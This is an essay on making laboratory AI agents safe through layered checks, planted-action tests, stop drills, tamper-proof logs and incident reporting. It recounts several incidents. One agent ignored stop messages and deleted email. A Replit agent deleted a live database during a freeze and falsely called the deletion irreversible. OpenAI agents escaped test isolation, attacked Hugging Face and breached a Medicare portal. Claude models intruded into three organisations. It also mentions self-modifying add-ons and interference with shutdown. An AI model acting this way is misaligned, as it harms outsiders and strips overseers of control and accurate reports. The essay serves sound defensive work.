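A person who trusts the automated reviewer completely adds only delay. To detect this, staff should run every layer on every planted action, even after another layer has stopped it. If the layers' errors are independent, about four of 200 planted actions should get past both the bounds check and the automated reviewer. If 12 do, the two layers share a weakness. The person should then judge the actions that both missed. Someone who catches 70 percent of such actions would have less than a 1 percent chance of approving four in a row, so even a test this small can expose a person who approves everything.

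The last row of the table matters most for open-ended AI, which is likely to propose actions that nobody has learned to recognise as dangerous. Training the person to catch 90 percent of the recognisable harmful actions would reduce the total only from 2.3 a year to about 1.7. If the laboratory instead gave the agent such small quantities that half of all otherwise harmful actions did no harm, whether or not anyone recognised them, the total would fall to about 1.2. Adding a mediocre layer that works in a different way can therefore prevent more harm than greatly improving an existing one.

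### When the average is not enough

At about 0.9 harmful actions a year, the expected loss is less than $900 a year if each one ruins a $1,000 plate, and a fourth layer would probably be a waste of money. If each one starts a $10 million fire, the expected loss is nearly $9 million a year, and the chance of at least one fire in the first year is about 58 percent.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the harmful actions that get through releases a pathogen that could start a pandemic. The laboratory can then expect 0.0009 releases a year, and a thousand such laboratories would together have one about every 14 months. A fourth independent layer that caught 90 percent of the remaining harmful actions would extend this to about 11 years. Multiplying the probability by the loss doesn't settle whether that is acceptable, because the loss has no known maximum.

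Testing can't rule out this harm either, because testers can only plant actions based on hazards that somebody has already imagined. When the possible harm is this large, the laboratory should make the action impossible by keeping the organism out of any room where the agent controls equipment.

### Drills, repeated tests and logs

Nobody used the emergency stop in the Toronto trial, and a laboratory should test its own before an emergency. The drill should start from where the supervisor will be, perhaps at home with a phone, while the agent is busy with a long job. Staff should time how long the last command takes to finish after the stop and note what the equipment does next. Shutting down the agent's computer may leave a heater at its last setting, while cutting all the power also turns off the cooling. Staff should run another drill with the network disconnected.

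The laboratory should repeat its tests after any change of model, tool or limit. Sheth and colleagues note that components that behave well on their own can produce harmful behaviour together, so the tests should cover the whole system. They also report that OpenClaw users can install "Self-Evolve" add-ons, which let an agent change its own configuration, prompts and memory without asking. Staff would then not know when to repeat the tests. A separate program could compare the agent's files with the tested version before each session and hold all consequential actions if anything differs.

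Logs are especially important because an open-ended system's behaviour is hard to reproduce. Sheth and colleagues point out that such a system keeps adapting, and that small early differences can lead to very different behaviour later. An investigator may therefore be unable to rerun the agent to see why it did something. The log has to record the exact command, the versions of the model and limits, the sensor readings, and what each reviewer saw and decided. The agent must not be able to edit it. A good test of the log is whether an outsider, given a random action from last month, can work out why it ran without asking the staff.

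### The deleted email

In the email case that Sheth and colleagues cite, a real failure from February 2026, an OpenClaw agent lost the instruction to ask first when its working memory filled up. The user was Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta. In her account, which the programmer Willison reproduces on a weblog, she sent the agent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., the last three telling it to stop, but it kept running commands. According to Fortune (2026), she had to run to the computer to stop it.

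Yue's attempts to stop the agent were only instructions, like the original limit. An account that could read mail but not delete it would have prevented the deletions no matter what the agent forgot. Yue noticed the failure because she was watching. Fortune reports that she described losing her entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

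The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but that inbox was too small to fill the agent's memory. A useful test would have filled the memory and then checked whether the agent could still delete anything. The equivalent in a laboratory is to test an agent at the end of a long campaign as well as at the beginning.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It did so during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. Lemkin had also told it not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

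The freeze evidently left the agent able to change the database. An effective freeze would have removed its write access or restricted it to a copy. The failure became apparent when the data disappeared. When questioned, the agent reported that it had run unauthorised commands.

The agent also said that the deletion could not be undone, and Lemkin seems to have believed it. But The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and Replit recovered the data, according to a Fast Company interview quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. An agent's claim that its own action can or cannot be undone is therefore poor evidence.

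### Agents that reached the open internet

The most serious well-documented cases of the second half of 2026 came from AI companies' own training and testing. In July, several models that OpenAI was testing broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). According to an investigation by the research institute METR, about 700 agents took part over six days, though earlier accounts had mentioned one or two (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*). About 1,200 agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, trying to work out how to get past a common hacking test.

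In this case, the agents bypassed an existing limit, the isolation of the test environment. The public learned of it from Hugging Face, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later, according to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. OpenAI has called this its most significant incident.

When OpenAI later reviewed its other runs, it found that its agents had also entered Australian government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that the worst breach was on 18 June, during an internal run. An agent researching public spending on medicines got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The portal held private information, but the agent did not access individuals' medical records.

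OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened, and notified Medicare on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The prime minister complained that the only notice was an email to a general government inbox. OpenAI said it had wanted to investigate first and give a full account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The agent had live internet access, and no alarm alerted a person while it was misusing that access. OpenAI has since added such an alarm and replaced live access in these research environments with a stored copy of the web. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) also describes the change to stored web pages. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), an executive told an Australian parliamentary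 inquiry that staff can immediately stop training if a model accesses the internet in a way it shouldn't. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have caught the June activity. This is plausible, but testing the monitoring with planted misuse would provide better evidence.

Anthropic had a similar problem with a simpler cause. It gave its Claude models hacking exercises and told them they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic explains that the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with the partner that helped run the tests. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Someone could have found the open connection before the first run by trying to load an outside web page.

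Neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations noticed the intrusions at the time. Anthropic found them only when it reviewed about 141,000 past runs, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*. If there were three such runs, one for each organisation, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2 percent chance of including any of them. Random checks are good for estimating how often common errors occur, but to find rare ones, a program has to search every log for something specific, such as a connection to an outside address.

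### Failures in automated laboratories

There appears to be no well-documented public case of an AI agent causing a fire, an injury or a toxic release in a self-driving laboratory. The documented failures are mostly smaller problems, like those in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026), which describes laboratories that run around the clock while students make repairs remotely.

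The closest example to a near miss is probably an automated synthesis in *Safe-SDL* that continued with an unwanted product of the same mass as the intended one. The missing limit was a second check of the product's identity, and nothing looked wrong at the step where the error happened. With other ingredients, the same error could have produced something toxic or explosive.

The lack of serious accidents is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. Suppose 20 laboratories had each let an agent run experiments for a year without a serious accident. By the $3/n$ rule, the true rate could still be as high as one accident per laboratory every seven years. If only a quarter of accidents became public, and none had been reported, the rate could be more than one per laboratory every two years. Agents have also worked mostly in testing and analysis so far, where less can go wrong than in synthesis.

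### What follows from these cases

All of these incidents did damage, but none was a global catastrophe. Replit recovered Lemkin's data, and Yue lost email. The breaches at Hugging Face and in Australia were much more serious because they affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part in a test. There is no sign in either case that anyone died or that the harm spread worldwide.

The cases are good evidence that instructions don't limit what an agent can do. Yue, Lemkin and Anthropic each relied on words to set out what an agent could or should do, but the agent had wider access. The failures didn't require malicious agents, since one had lost an instruction and others had false information about where they were. The cases also show that serious failures can go unnoticed for weeks, even at companies with extensive expertise and complete logs.

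These failures are much weaker evidence about how well approval works, because in most of them there was no approval gate before the harmful action. They show what can happen without a gate, but not how often a tired chemist would approve the wrong reaction. They also don't give an accident rate, since nobody knows how many agents had similar access and did nothing wrong. People hear about failures partly because someone chose to publicise them, as Yue and Lemkin both did on social media.

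These accidents also don't show how large future ones could be. The loss from a deleted database is limited, and there may be a backup. An agent with the same defect and access to a pathogen could do far more harm, but these cases are no basis for estimating how likely that is.

### Who collects the reports

Several public databases collect AI incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and includes the Replit case and the email case (*Incident 1542*). The OECD runs a monitor that sorts reports into incidents and hazards and gives its reasons. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that, by October 2026, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, including deleted files, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls.

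These databases must be far from complete. Mawson also reports that OpenAI alone disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, more than the Vienna database's total for all companies. Part of the difference may come from counting many similar cases as one incident. None of the three databases is specifically for laboratories, and small laboratory accidents, such as an overheated flask, rarely make the news.

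Laboratories already have to report some accidents. US employers must tell the workplace safety regulator about a death within eight hours, and about a hospital admission, amputation or lost eye within 24 hours. The NIH guidelines also require reports of accidents with recombinant DNA. But these rules depend on the injury or the material, so a report need not mention that an AI agent chose the experiment, and a near miss with ordinary chemicals may not require a report.

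OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the Medicare breach, according to Xinhua. A rule written for intrusions into computer systems might not cover an accident with a laboratory reactor. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) argues that the field needs safeguards against everything from near misses to catastrophic failures, and a shared record of near misses would be an easy first step.

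Near misses are also far more common than accidents, so laboratories can learn from them faster. In the imaginary laboratory with three independent layers, about 15 harmful actions a year get past the bounds check. The automated reviewer or the person stops about 14 of these, and an average of 0.9 a year is carried out. If 50 such laboratories pooled their records, they would have nearly 700 near misses a year. Each report should give the version of the agent, the exact command, the layers that passed it and the one that stopped it. If the command contains instructions for making something dangerous, the laboratory should send that part only to the people who need it.
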